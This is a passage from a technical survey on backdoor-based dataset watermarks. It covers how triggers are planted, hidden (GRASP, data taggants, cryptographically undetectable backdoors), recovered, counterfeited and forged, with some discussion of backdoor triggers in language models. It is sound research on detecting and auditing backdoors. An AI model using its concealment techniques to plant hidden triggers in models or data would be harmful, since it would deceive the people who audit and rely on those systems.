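Information can also flow from the model back to the dataset. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) estimates a pattern v that changes the predicted labels of the target class's training pictures when the method subtracts it from them. It then removes every picture x in that class for which

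f(x − v) ≠ t

where t here is the target label. If subtracting the pattern turns a "dog" back into a ship, the picture probably carried the trigger. After the researchers removed these pictures and retrained the network, the attack no longer worked.

If the trigger is a solid patch, the searcher can look for its pixels. In the CIFAR-10 example, searching all 50,000 pictures for nine white pixels in the right corner would find the 50 marked pictures that the detector missed. It would also find clean pictures with white backgrounds, but most of these wouldn't be mislabeled as "dog".

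*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses a direct equivalent for text. It groups training examples by their internal representations, then looks for words and phrases that are unusually common in the suspicious groups. It adds these words and phrases to clean examples and trains the model to ignore them. The paper evaluates only the whole procedure, not how accurately it flags samples or recovers the triggers. Microsoft's method similarly searches for recurring strings in leaked text, but doesn't need the training set.

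The evidence for a real trigger is stronger if trigger inversion on the model and an average of the flagged pictures both show the same white square. The square has 900 possible positions, so two unrelated errors would seldom produce the same one. But the errors may be related if one network supplies both the flagged pictures and the inverted trigger, because both may reflect the same shortcut, such as blond hair. Training a second network and inverting the trigger from it, without using the flagged pictures, would make the two results more independent.

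The table separates the combinations that researchers have tested from those that remain proposals. None of the tests used a dataset watermark.

| Combination | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger samples and a search of the same model | Tested in *BEAGLE* | Recovered triggers work 96% of the time on average |
| Trigger samples from some models, used to guide searches of others | Tested in *BEAGLE* | Better detection of the same type of trigger |
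| Pattern from the model, used to clean the training set | Tested in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* | Attack stops working after retraining |
| Repeated pictures in the data, then a search of two models | One case in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* | Birthday-cake pattern recovered from both |
| Common phrases in flagged text, used for retraining | Tested only as a complete procedure | Quality of the recovered trigger unknown |
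| Averaged picture as the starting point for inversion | Proposal | – |
| Agreement between separate dataset and model searches as a formal test | Proposal | – |

### Testing a candidate trigger

A recovered pattern needs testing on inputs held out from the search, because a pattern tuned to 100 particular pictures may seem more effective than it is. The following routine combines checks from several of these papers.

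The searcher measures the pattern's success rate by adding it to at least 100 held-out pictures from outside the target class and counting how many get the target label. Pictures that already got that label without the pattern should not count. If 90 of 100 get it, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%. In language models, success rate can also help choose between candidate triggers. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery methods on about 800 backdoored models. Ranking candidate tokens by how often they caused the bad behaviour recovered the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, while gradient-based searches failed.

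The searcher compares the recovered pattern with 99 random patterns of the same size, put in the same place. If the recovered pattern is no better than the random ones, it has only about a 1% chance of ranking first. For an overlay, the random patterns should also have the same strength. Scrambling the recovered pattern's pixels is a useful extra check because it keeps the colours and destroys the shape.

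Beating random patterns isn't enough to confirm a candidate that came from inversion. Inversion searches for a pattern that works, so its result would probably beat 99 random ones even on a clean model.

Testing a recovered trigger on clean models matters because a trigger can have a high success rate even in a network that nobody has tampered with. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) classified a network as backdoored if a recovered trigger worked more than 80% of the time. This rule caught 94% of backdoored networks but also flagged half of the ten clean ones, which the researchers attribute to inadvertent backdoors.

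A developer with the training data can build good reference models by removing every picture that contains the candidate pattern and retraining several times. If the pattern worked because of those pictures, it should now fail. If it still works, it relies on something else the networks learned. Failure on ten out of ten reference models is reassuring, but the pattern could still work on up to about 26% of such models (a one-sided 95% bound). The comparison also can't distinguish a planted pattern from an accidental one such as the birthday cake, because removing the pictures would weaken both.

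**A dataset may contain more than one trigger.** Averaging two triggers can produce a pattern that matches neither. *BEAGLE* can group triggers after recovering them. Given 35 models backdoored with seven types of attack, it formed 11 groups, which separated the three reflection pictures and the three stripe patterns. But it assumes that all the samples from one model use the same trigger, so it wouldn't by itself separate several triggers in one watermarked dataset.

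The searcher can instead group the flagged pictures by the position and appearance of their distilled regions, then recover a candidate trigger from each group and test it separately. Two candidates that match the same training pictures are probably versions of one trigger. If they match different pictures, the searcher can remove one group and retrain the network. The other group's trigger should still work if it is separate. Training the network to ignore one candidate is a less reliable check because it can also weaken other triggers, as it did in Wang and colleagues' test with nine triggers.

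## Which watermark triggers are hard to recover, and why?

The white square in the CIFAR-10 example is easy to recover because it looks identical in every marked picture, it always leads to "dog", and the marked pictures are concentrated in one class, where their labels are wrong. Detectors look for these regularities, and designers of newer watermarks have removed them one by one. But every design still keeps some regularity, because the owner's test relies on it.

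| Design | What the searcher loses | What the searcher could still look for |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-label watermark | Wrong labels | A repeated pattern in one class, and one target label |
| Untargeted watermark with wrong labels | The target label | A repeated pattern and wrong labels |
| Untargeted watermark with correct labels | The target label, the wrong labels and any sight of the trigger in the data | A fixed patch in the owner's queries |
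| Sample-specific watermark | The repeated pattern | One target label |
| Domain watermark (correct answers on strange pictures) | Mistakes of any kind | Unusual skill at one strange style |
| Data taggants (secret noise pictures with secret labels) | Any pattern that works on ordinary pictures | Clusters of altered pictures, and noise pictures among the queries |

### Correct labels

The owner of a clean-label watermark marks only real dogs, so a network can learn the class from fur and ears and ignore the square. Tang, Feng and colleagues prevent this by spoiling the normal features first. They change a picture x in small steps:

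x ← clip(x + α·sign(∇L))

L is an existing network's loss on the correct label, ∇L shows how each pixel affects that loss, and α is the step size. The clip keeps every pixel close to its original value. The network eventually stops recognising the dog, although a person still does. The owner then adds the square, which is now the easiest clue for a new network to learn. For film reviews, Tang and colleagues insert words or swap them for synonyms until a classifier mislabels the review, then add the trigger.

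When every label is correct, checks for wrong labels no longer work, but trigger inversion and averaging still do. If 500 of the 5,000 dog images carry the white square, the class average at those pixels is about 14 standard errors too bright, slightly more than in the mislabelled version. A fixed pattern with one target label therefore stays fairly easy to recover.

### No single target label

*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) proposes two watermarks designed so that nobody can use them to force a chosen answer. The simpler one, UBW-P, stamps a fixed pattern on pictures and gives each one a random label. A network trained on these pictures then predicts unpredictable labels when the pattern is present. The paper measures this by calculating the entropy of the predicted labels for stamped pictures of each true class, then averaging over the classes. On CIFAR-10,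 an ordinary patch backdoor scored 0 and UBW-P scored 2.25, out of a maximum of 2.30 for ten classes (using natural logarithms).

The owner's test therefore changes to measure how far the stamp lowers the probability of the correct label. The average drop must exceed 0.25. On CIFAR-10, the average drop was 0.76, with a p-value of 10⁻³⁶.

Random labels also make a trigger harder to recover because they spread the stamped pictures across classes. If the owner of the example dataset stamps 500 pictures and labels them at random, each class of 5,000 receives about 50 of them, or 1%. The white square then raises the average brightness of a class by only 1.4 standard errors, compared with 13 when all 500 are in the "dog" class. Searches that test one label at a time also have no target label to find, since no label is unusually easy to reach.

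The second design, UBW-C, keeps all the labels correct and leaves the trigger, a visible patch, out of the training data. The owner instead adds faint noise to some training pictures, different for each one. An optimiser chooses the noise so that training on these pictures changes the network's weights in nearly the same direction as training it to fail on pictures with the patch. The network therefore learns to react to the patch, but averaging the training pictures cannot reveal it.

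Li, Bai and colleagues tested both designs on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data watermarked. The figures for the last two detectors in the table are the shares of flagged pictures that were watermarked.

| Detector | Measure | Ordinary patch | UBW-P | UBW-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | Look of the reconstructed pattern | Similar to the trigger | Meaningless | Meaningless |
| STRIP | Average entropy of stamped pictures | 0.009 | 1.54 | 1.20 |
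| Spectral signatures | Watermarked share of flagged pictures | – | 11.0% | 9.4% |
| Activation clustering | Watermarked share of flagged pictures | – | 52.6% | 20.5% |

The spectral method did no better than flagging pictures at random, in which case about 10% of the flagged pictures would be watermarked. Li, Bai and colleagues also count activation clustering as a failure, at least to some extent, but more than half of the UBW-P pictures it flagged were watermarked. In the running example, only 15% of the flagged pictures were watermarked, and their average still showed the square clearly. UBW-P uses a fixed black-and-white square, so averaging the flagged pictures would probably expose it. These percentages don't show how many of the watermarked pictures each method found.

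The *Neural Cleanse* result is based on images of the reconstructed patterns, with no anomaly index. The STRIP figures don't include a comparison with clean images, so they don't give an error rate.

Li, Bai and colleagues also argue that UBW-C gets past *Neural Cleanse*, SentiNet and STRIP because its patterns are sample-specific. The noise in the training data is sample-specific, but the owner stamps the same visible patch on every picture in the verification queries. A service that logs two matched pairs of queries could recover this patch by subtraction, as it could any other patch.

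With these designs, a searcher who finds a patch that confuses the model learns little about the owner's patch, because many patches can hide part of an object and lower the probability of the correct label. When Li, Bai and colleagues tested a UBW-C model with the wrong trigger, that probability fell by 0.19 on average. Without a margin, the wrong trigger would have passed the ownership test with a p-value of 10⁻⁸.

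### A different pattern for every picture

In *SSCL-BW*, Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *SSCL-BW*, replace the stamp with a generator, a neural network that takes a picture and returns a slightly altered copy. Every picture gets its own alteration. The owner trains the generator to minimise

L = a·L_t + b·L_nt + c·L_p

L_t rewards changes that stop an existing classifier from recognising pictures of the target class, for the same reason that Tang, Feng and colleagues spoil the normal features. L_nt rewards changes that make that classifier label pictures of other classes as the target class. L_p penalises visible differences. The owner alters some target-class pictures before release and keeps the generator secret for the test.

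The altered test pictures produced the target label 98% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 83% of the time on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The target probability rose by an average of 0.96 for the CIFAR-10 model trained on watermarked data, but did not rise for a clean model.

Wang, Qiao and colleagues describe the marks as hard to detect automatically, but they ran no backdoor detector. They tested only fine-tuning and pruning, which try to remove a watermark without finding it. Hou and colleagues' comparison of query filters gives some idea of how detectors might perform. STRIP failed against ISSBA, which, like these marks, gives each picture its own pattern. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC don't need the pattern to repeat, and both had high AUCs against ISSBA.

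*SSCL-BW* keeps a fixed target label, so someone with the model's weights could search for that label and then train their own generator, much as UNICORN does. That generator might activate the watermark while altering images quite differently from the owner's generator. Full recovery would require reproducing the changes the owner's generator makes to any image.

A searcher who has an unmarked copy of the data can skip much of this work by subtracting the original images from the published ones. The difference shows which images the owner altered and exactly how, whatever the trigger's design. Owners can't prevent this comparison if they watermark a dataset that is already public, such as CIFAR-10.

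### Correct answers on strange pictures

*Domain Watermark* (Guo, Li et al., 2023) trains the network to recognise objects in an unusual style that makes other networks fail, so the watermark doesn't depend on wrong answers.

The owner first creates the style with a generator that distorts pictures so that the features a network extracts from them have as little as possible in common with those of the originals, while a penalty keeps the classes distinct. Distorted pictures would be obvious in a published dataset, so the owner instead releases ordinary training pictures with faint changes of at most 16 brightness levels out of 255. An optimiser selects changes that make a network trained on these pictures good at classifying pictures in the strange style, but no better at classifying pictures in other strange styles.

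A watermarked CIFAR-10 network classified 90% of the distorted pictures correctly, compared with 13% for a clean one. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 58% and 6%. The owner tests whether the probability of the correct label stays nearly as high on distorted pictures as on ordinary ones. It fell by only 0.04 for the watermarked CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.80 for a clean one. Clean networks trained with heavy random distortions classified 30% of the owner's distorted pictures correctly, which is far too few for the test to wrongly flag an innocent developer.

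Guo and colleagues tried three detectors on CIFAR-10:

- ShrinkPad, which shrinks and pads a query to see whether the prediction changes, caught 87 of 900 watermarked pictures.
- SCALE-UP had an AUC of about 0.58.
- *Neural Cleanse* gave the label they examined an anomaly index below 2, and its reconstructed pattern was a dense blur.

The last result is little evidence of how well the watermark is hidden, because *Neural Cleanse* looks for a shortcut to one label and this network has none. A suitable method would look for a distortion that the suspicious model handles well and networks trained on other data don't. It would need reference networks and would have to search a huge space of possible distortions, but neither requirement makes it impossible.

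The SCALE-UP result conflicts with an independent test by Shao and colleagues, in which the same filter nearly eliminated the domain watermark with a modest loss of accuracy. A filter with an AUC of 0.58 could not do that. The two teams may have generated different styles, since each run of the generator can produce a new one, and the watermark was also weaker in Shao and colleagues' model. Whatever the reason, the AUC reported by the watermark's developers isn't a safe guide to how well the next domain watermark will resist filtering.

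### Secret keys instead of triggers

*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) uses a set of secret keys instead of a pattern that works on many pictures. Each key is a picture of random noise that the owner generates and pairs with a random label. The owner then faintly alters some training pictures so that a network trained on them gives each noise picture its secret label. The method chooses these changes by matching gradients, as UBW-C does, and leaves every training label correct.

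The test is simple to calculate. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a model that never saw the altered data has a 1% chance of including a random label among its ten best guesses. If it does so for z or more of K keys by luck, the probability is

P(Z ≥ z) = Σⱼ₌z^K C(K, j)·0.01ʲ·0.99^(K−j)

With ten keys, the probability of three hits by chance is about 0.0001. Bouaziz and colleagues altered 0.1% of ImageNet and used the same kind of network and training recipe for the owner and the developer. In that setup, the models hit 87.5% of the keys on average.

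They ran three poisoning detectors on the altered dataset. Each flagged the altered pictures about as often as any others.

| Detector | Share of all pictures flagged | Share of altered pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 7.7% | 6.9% |
| Activation clustering | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| Spectral method | 10.8% | 12.7% |

The owner alters pictures only in the classes that match the keys' labels, so 0.1% of ImageNet, split equally among ten keys, is about 128 pictures per key, or a tenth of a typical class. At that concentration, the better detectors found nearly all the altered pictures in many ordinary watermarks. The pictures here are probably harder to find because they share no strong feature that a network needs to classify them.

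The altered pictures may still have something in common. In another test, Bouaziz and colleagues gave the searcher a network trained on the original data and the names of the affected classes. A nearest-neighbour detector found almost none of the altered pictures, and a clustering method that flags isolated points did worse than chance. But they saw that some of its clusters contained many altered pictures close together. Searching for unusually tight groups might therefore find pictures that the search for outliers missed, though they leave this question open.

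Recovering the keys from the model looks hopeless because countless noise images produce any given label, and nothing distinguishes the owner's. A substitute key wouldn't help pass the owner's test either, since the test counts only the original keys. However, the owner's queries could reveal the keys. Ten images of pure noise would stand out in the log of a service that receives photographs, and anyone who noticed them would have the exact keys.

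### An independent comparison

The figures so far come mostly from the watermarks' own designers. Du and colleagues compared several designs under the same conditions, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of celebrity faces, with two kinds of network for each. They measured audit accuracy, the rate at which the owner's check gives the right answer. One attack trained the finished model further on clean data. Another used *Neural Cleanse*, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it. The table averages their results over the six combinations of dataset and network, at a watermarking rate of 10%.

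| Watermark | No attack (%) | Further training (%) | *Neural Cleanse* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, wrong labels | 94.8 | 91.0 | 86.8 |
| Patch, correct labels | 83.0 | 71.6 | 72.2 |
| Faint overlay, wrong labels | 94.4 | 90.6 | 86.8 |
| Faint overlay, correct labels | 82.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Untargeted, wrong labels | 87.0 | 80.4 | 77.1 |
| Untargeted, correct labels | 82.2 | 79.1 | 72.6 |

The untargeted watermark with correct labels lost 6.5 points more under *Neural Cleanse* than under further training, the largest such difference for any design in the table. The difference was 4.2 points for the plain patch, which *Neural Cleanse* reconstructs well. If untargeted watermarks defeat *Neural Cleanse*, it should not weaken them more than further training does.

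This doesn't show that *Neural Cleanse* found the untargeted trigger, because Du and colleagues report the audit's accuracy, not the reconstructed patterns. Training a network to answer correctly despite one patch may also make other patches less likely to confuse it, which would weaken an untargeted watermark even if its trigger was never recovered.

Clean-label marks were also more vulnerable to noise. When Du and colleagues added slight random noise to the model's outputs, audit accuracy for the clean-label patch fell to between 49% and 56% in all six combinations, while accuracy for the patch with wrong labels stayed at 88% or higher. Training with correct labels leaves the network with a weaker response to the patch, which noise can hide more easily.

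### The price of a faint mark

An owner can make any watermark harder to find by marking fewer pictures, but if too few are marked, the owner's test stops working. Tang, Feng and colleagues measured where this happens for their clean-label patch. They ran the test on 200 pictures at a time and counted it as passed if the trigger raised the target probability by significantly more than 0.1.

| Dataset | Marked pictures | Share of target class | Trigger success (%) | Tests passed (%) |
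|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1% | 46.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5% | 60.0 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 10% | 88.3 | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5 | 1% | 11.8 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25 | 5% | 28.6 | 56.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50 | 10% | 52.2 | 100 |

The first row is the best result for an owner who wants to hide the trigger. Marking 50 of 50,000 pictures was enough to verify the watermark almost every time. The trigger is probably hard to recover at that rate, though this is untested. A white square in 1% of a class would barely show in the class average, and spectral signatures are also much weaker at that share. Searching the model would also be difficult, because *Neural Cleanse* looks for a stamp that works on more than 99% of pictures, and this one works on less than half.

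This option isn't available when classes are small. One per cent of a Tiny ImageNet class is five pictures, and with so few marked, the ownership test failed every time. To verify reliably, the owner had to mark 10% of the class, a share at which the best detectors in the earlier comparisons did well. For text, marking 1% of one class was enough. A trigger word in film reviews then worked more than 99% of the time on one collection and 90% on another, and every ownership test succeeded.

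Du and colleagues found a gentler decline on CIFAR-10. Cutting the watermarking rate from 10% to 1%, which is still 500 pictures, lowered audit accuracy from 84.5% to 80.8% for the clean-label patch, from 88.4% to 84.5% for the untargeted watermark with wrong labels, and from 84.2% to 83.2% for the one with correct labels.

Data taggants weaken much more suddenly. Models hit 87.5% of the keys when 0.1% of ImageNet was altered, but 5% when 0.01% was altered. At the lower level, the combined result from four models was no longer significant.

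Hidden marks also depend more on the developer's choices, because the owner tunes the noise to one network and it may not work on another. Tang, Feng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 watermark passed every test on the architecture they had tuned it for, but only 65.5% and 58% of tests on two others. Taggants tuned on one family of networks and tested on another, with a different training recipe, hit about one key in ten. A clean model has almost a 10% chance of doing as well, so an owner with a single suspicious model would not have enough evidence. UBW-C transferred better, with success rates of 74% to 79% on three architectures it wasn't tuned for.

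### Backdoors that reject near misses

Inversion rarely needs to find the exact trigger. A network that has learned the white square will usually also react to eight white pixels out of nine, or to a light grey square, and the search can use these partial matches to move closer to the trigger. Two techniques from research on attacks remove these partial matches.

GRASP, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Shaping* (2023), adds a second group of stamped pictures to the training data, with correct labels and the trigger distorted by random noise. The network learns to associate the exact square with "dog" and to ignore slightly altered squares. BELT, which Qiu and colleagues published the same year, does much the same with weakened versions of the trigger. They use the term exclusivity for the resulting property, which is that the backdoor activates for its own trigger and little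 else. In their tests, four older attacks strengthened in this way evaded seven defences.

Around an ordinary trigger, the score for "dog" rises gradually over a wide area, and a search that starts anywhere in that area can follow the gradient to the peak. GRASP shrinks the area to a narrow spike. The score around the spike is flat, so the gradient there carries no information about the trigger.

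A small reduction in the width of the working region matters because triggers have many dimensions. A 3×3 colour square has 27 adjustable values, so halving the region's width in each one shrinks its volume by a factor of 2²⁷, or about 134 million, and makes a random starting point that much less likely to fall inside.

A dataset owner could copy GRASP's method, since it requires changes only to the data. Gu and colleagues used the same principle when they gave correct labels to text containing only part of their trigger phrase. But the method protects only against searches of the model. The "dog" class still contains 500 identical white squares, so someone with the training data could average the pictures as before, and the distorted squares in other classes would give further clues. The watermark also becomes less tolerant of image changes. If the developer's service compresses or resizes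 incoming pictures, the owner's own stamp may come to resemble the distorted squares that the network has learned to ignore.

### How many guesses does a search need?

Hwang and Seok's definition of a functional trigger lets us count how many candidates a searcher must try if they can only send queries.

A three-word trigger drawn from a 30,000-word vocabulary could be any of N = 2.7 × 10¹³ phrases. If exactly one phrase works, every phrase is equally likely to be the one, and the others have no effect on the model's output, then each failed guess rules out only that phrase. Under these assumptions, no strategy can have more than a q/N chance of finding the trigger within q guesses. The search takes about 1.35 × 10¹³ guesses on average, or more than 400 years at 1,000 guesses a second.

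If instead each correct word in the right position raises the target probability a little, the searcher can try all 30,000 words in the first position, keep the best, and move on to the next position. That takes 90,000 guesses, or a minute and a half. The trigger is the same length in both cases, and the search is faster only because partly correct triggers also raise the target probability.

The search is shorter when many phrases work, even if near misses give it no signal. If a share ρ of all candidates is functional, random guessing succeeds after about 1/ρ attempts, so when one phrase in a million works, the search takes about a million guesses. An owner who wants to prevent functional recovery therefore has to keep ρ tiny and also keep near misses from giving a signal. Ordinary training does neither. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, for example, fragments of the trigger often worked.

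The limit also assumes that the searcher sees only the model's answers. A searcher with the weights can use gradients and attention patterns, and one with the training data can look for repeated phrases. The owner's verification queries contain the trigger itself. With access to any of these, the number of guesses may not matter.

### Can a trigger be provably undetectable?

Cryptography offers stronger protection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that a model's builder can hide a backdoor that no efficient procedure will find. "Efficient" here means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the secret key's size. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient procedure can solve certain problems.

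Their more general construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone with the matching public key can check. A simple version works like this:

1. The builder trains an ordinary classifier.
2. The builder treats most of a picture as the message and reserves the faintest details of some pixels for a signature.
3. The builder adds a component that checks whether those details form a valid signature for the rest of the picture.
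4. If they do, the model gives the builder's chosen answer. Otherwise it gives the classifier's ordinary answer.

A random picture has a negligible chance of carrying a valid signature. Anyone who found a picture on which the backdoored model and the ordinary classifier disagreed would have forged a signature, which the security of the signature scheme rules out. A searcher who can only send queries therefore gets no signal about whether they are getting closer to the trigger. Seeing the trigger used in a query log doesn't help either, because each picture needs its own signature. None of the dataset watermarks above can offer this protection against a query log.

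The guarantee covers only queries, and someone who can read the weights might notice the component that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction for a simpler type of model called random Fourier features. This model computes many values of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)) from an input x, where g and b are random, and learns a weight for each value. The builder draws the g's from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Moving the input along that direction shifts every angle by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine and flips the model's decision. Even with the full model and its training data, telling these g's from ordinary random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

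Neither construction is available to a dataset owner, who controls only the data. In the first, the builder adds a component to the finished model. In the second, the builder follows the normal training procedure on untouched data and rigs only the random numbers. An owner who also supplied the training code, or a partly trained model for developers to start from, might be able to use the second, but only with the simple models that the proof covers.

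The owner could try to teach the network the signature check by putting valid signatures in 500 pictures and labelling them "dog", but ordinary training would be unlikely to learn it. Networks can learn to detect a white square from a few hundred pictures because partial progress, such as a unit that responds to brightness in one corner, already lowers the loss. A signature scheme is designed so that an almost valid signature looks no different from a random string, so neither training nor a search for the trigger has a gradient to follow.

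## What does a recovered trigger prove?

Suppose an auditor searches a company's CIFAR-10 model and recovers a white square that makes the model label almost any picture "dog". The dataset's owner wants to conclude that the company used the data. That conclusion depends on four claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond the row above | What could still be wrong |
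|---|---|---|
| The model reacts to this pattern | A high success rate on new pictures, well above that of random patterns | Some patterns work on models that nobody has tampered with |
| Someone planted the reaction | The pattern fails on similar models trained without the suspected data, and nobody fitted it to this model | An attacker or another owner may have planted it |
| This owner planted it | A record of the trigger from before anyone else could have recovered it | The owner may have put the same trigger in several datasets |
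| The developer trained the model on this owner's dataset | A link between the trigger and this dataset alone, with other sources ruled out | The developer may have had a licence, or used only part of the data |

Most tests of watermarks check whether models trained on the watermarked data respond to the trigger. Li, Zhu and colleagues, for example, require every such model to respond to stamped pictures differently from models trained on the clean version. An owner who has observed this response in a model needs to know that models trained on other data don't respond this way, which no number of successful tests on watermarked models can establish.

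Even a correct result doesn't show how much of the dataset the developer used. Shao and colleagues count a model as trained on a dataset if its developer used any part of it.

### Other reasons why a pattern might work

The recovered pattern may be a universal adversarial pattern that pushes pictures towards one label even in a clean network. Some of these patterns work on many networks, so testing them on a few clean models would expose them. Others depend on the quirks of one network and fail on the rest, as a planted trigger would, so this test can't distinguish them from a trigger.

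A natural feature of the class, such as a patch of fur for dogs, can have the same effect as a watermark trigger. Comparison with clean models works well for telling the two apart, because clean models should respond to fur too.

A malicious backdoor is harder to rule out because it is technically the same as a watermark. A white square in the corner is a standard trigger in backdoor research. If an attacker poisoned a different image dataset with that square, a model trained on that dataset could respond to the square exactly as if it had been trained on the owner's watermarked data.

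The developer may also have trained on the marked pictures without knowing it. A data broker could have copied the owner's 50,000 pictures into a larger collection and sold it without naming the source. Or the developer may have started from another company's watermarked model and never held the pictures. The trigger works in both cases, so only records of where the data and the model came from can distinguish them from deliberate copying.

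### Counterfeit triggers for a watermarked model

Searches of image classifiers often return a patch that works but looks different from the planted one. In *Forging the Unforgeable*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) produced such patterns on purpose. They imagine a developer who trained on a watermarked dataset and, once accused, makes a counterfeit trigger to dispute the claim. The developer finds the marked images, works out the target label, and trains a small generator to produce a pattern that affects the watermarked model as the owner's trigger does, without changing a clean model's outputs.

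Li, Liu and colleagues tested eight triggers from six watermarking methods on two kinds of network and two image collections. In all 32 combinations, the counterfeit trigger produced the target label at least 86.9% of the time. In the hardest case, a faint line on ImageNet pictures, it worked more often than the owner's trigger, which worked 81.0% of the time. The counterfeits also passed the ownership test on the models' probabilities in every combination. In the examples they compared, the original and the counterfeit looked clearly different, and different parts of the picture drove the model's prediction.

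The paper also proves that if two patterns produce the same responses, no test based only on responses can tell them apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions. Finding such patterns is harder, and the paper does so in its experiments.

Two of the supporting results are weaker. For clean models, the paper repeatedly lists the same average gain for the original and the counterfeit, to two significant figures. That would be a strange coincidence for patterns that look so different, so the counterfeits may not have had separate controls. The paper also reports that a detector identified marked pictures with 90.2% to 100% accuracy, with the lowest figure for the plain patch and line triggers. At the paper's 10% watermarking rate, a detector that flagged nothing would be right 90% of the time, so 90.2% is weak evidence of detection if the test pictures had the same rate.

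A counterfeit trigger is a poor defence because it doesn't explain why the owner's trigger works. If the counterfeit has no effect on clean models, it is further evidence that the accused model has a backdoor. But it does show that the owner's pattern isn't the only one that works, and without dated records, it lets the developer dispute whose pattern came first.

For language models, the evidence comes from alternative triggers that resemble the original. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, made ten alternatives for each of three backdoors by splitting the original trigger by syllables or characters. Alternatives of this kind also set off harmful answers in two 7-billion-parameter models, and they conclude that the trigger is "not unique". But because the alternatives are fragments of the original, this is little evidence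 that unrelated phrases would work. They also conclude that the trigger's position hardly matters, but one of their backdoors worked on 66% of prompts with the trigger at the start and only 18% with it at the end.

### False claims against models that never saw the data

In a forgery attack, a dishonest claimant makes an unrelated model appear to have learned from the claimant's data. Shao and colleagues tested this on a model trained without a watermark, using five standard adversarial methods. Four of the methods calculate a separate change for each picture, and the fifth finds one change to use on every picture. The forger had the model's weights in the white-box tests and only its outputs in the black-box tests.

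The table shows the highest success rates, in percent.

| Watermark | No forgery | White-box, separate changes | White-box, one change for all | Black-box, any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVBW (fixed target label) | 10.0 | 98.4 | 65.6 | 35.1 |
| UBW (any wrong label) | 11.7 | 100 | 71.1 | 38.0 |
| Domain watermark | 11.7 | 89.4 | 66.4 | 35.2 |
| *ZeroMark* | 10.0 | 98.4 | 68.3 | 12.0 |

All ten forgeries passed the statistical tests for UBW and for DVBW, the watermark by Li, Zhu and colleagues. Only one passed for *ZeroMark*, with a p-value of 0.01. *ZeroMark* compares the secret pattern with the direction of the model's decision boundary, so making the model give pictures the target label isn't enough to pass. But the white-box success rates for *ZeroMark* and DVBW are almost identical, which suggests that the forger aimed at the label in both cases. A forger who aimed at the boundary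 directions might do better against *ZeroMark*.

Some of the weaker forgeries should have failed. One black-box attack raised DVBW's success rate only from 10% to 17%, but its p-value was still practically zero. A rise of seven percentage points would be very unlikely to pass with Li, Zhu and colleagues' 20-point margin, so the benchmark probably used a smaller margin or none.

The 10% starting rate probably reflects pictures that already belonged to the target class. If so, the best black-box forgery moved (35.1 − 10)/90, or about 28%, of the other pictures into that class. With 100 pairs and the 20-point margin, a forgery must move about 33% to pass the test, so this one would probably have failed too. The white-box pattern that applied the same change to every picture moved about 62% and would still have passed.

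Untargeted watermarks depend even more on the margin. Li, Bai and colleagues report that the test for UBW-C accepts a trigger the owner never planted when the margin is below 0.15, and that a larger margin makes the test more likely to miss real copying.

### Committing to the trigger before publication

An owner can prevent a dispute over who had the trigger first by recording it before releasing the data. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest registering a cryptographic hash on a blockchain or with a trusted timestamping service. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or find another file that produces it, so the owner can publish the string and reveal the file only if there is a dispute.

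The file should contain the trigger, the target label, the test procedure, the published dataset and a long random string. Without the random string, anyone could find a simple trigger by hashing every possibility and comparing the results with the commitment. A 3×3 white square, for example, can occupy only 900 positions in a CIFAR-10 picture, and with ten possible target labels that makes 9,000 combinations. Including the dataset lets a judge check that the published pictures carry the trigger.

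A timestamped commitment rules out the counterfeits in *Forging the Unforgeable*, because the developer makes them only after the accusation. It also rules out a pattern fitted to a particular model, provided the timestamp is older than the model. Few owners have such a record. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute this to cost and complexity, and note that owners usually share datasets through simple links, which don't record when the watermark was created.

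Commitments don't stop someone from registering many patterns and later revealing only the one that works. If each pattern had a 1% chance of passing the test on a clean model, a claimant with 1,000 patterns could expect ten to pass. A register would therefore have to disclose how many patterns each claimant has recorded. A claimant could also register a pattern based on natural features, such as fur, and that pattern would probably pass the test on models that don't exist yet.

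### Independent judges and independent models

The 2022 paper *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* allows for a judge, a trusted third party who runs the verification instead of the owner. If the judge chooses the pictures and stamps one committed pattern on all of them, the 98% forgeries become impossible because they need a separate change for each picture. A judge who has the weights can also test the model without sending the trigger to the developer's server.

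A third-party auditor who runs an unreliable test still gets unreliable results. Shao and colleagues leave auditors out of their analysis because an auditor doesn't affect how the methods work. An auditor would help most if they could inspect the training data, because finding the marked pictures there would be much better evidence of copying than any reaction to a trigger.

The judge can also test the pattern on models whose developers didn't use the dataset. These models should do the same task and have similar designs, since a pattern may fail on a very different network for reasons unrelated to the data. This check exposes natural features and adversarial patterns that work on many networks, but not a pattern fitted to the accused model, which may fail on all the others. A pattern committed to before the model existed can't have been fitted to it, so a convincing claim needs both this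 check and a prior commitment.

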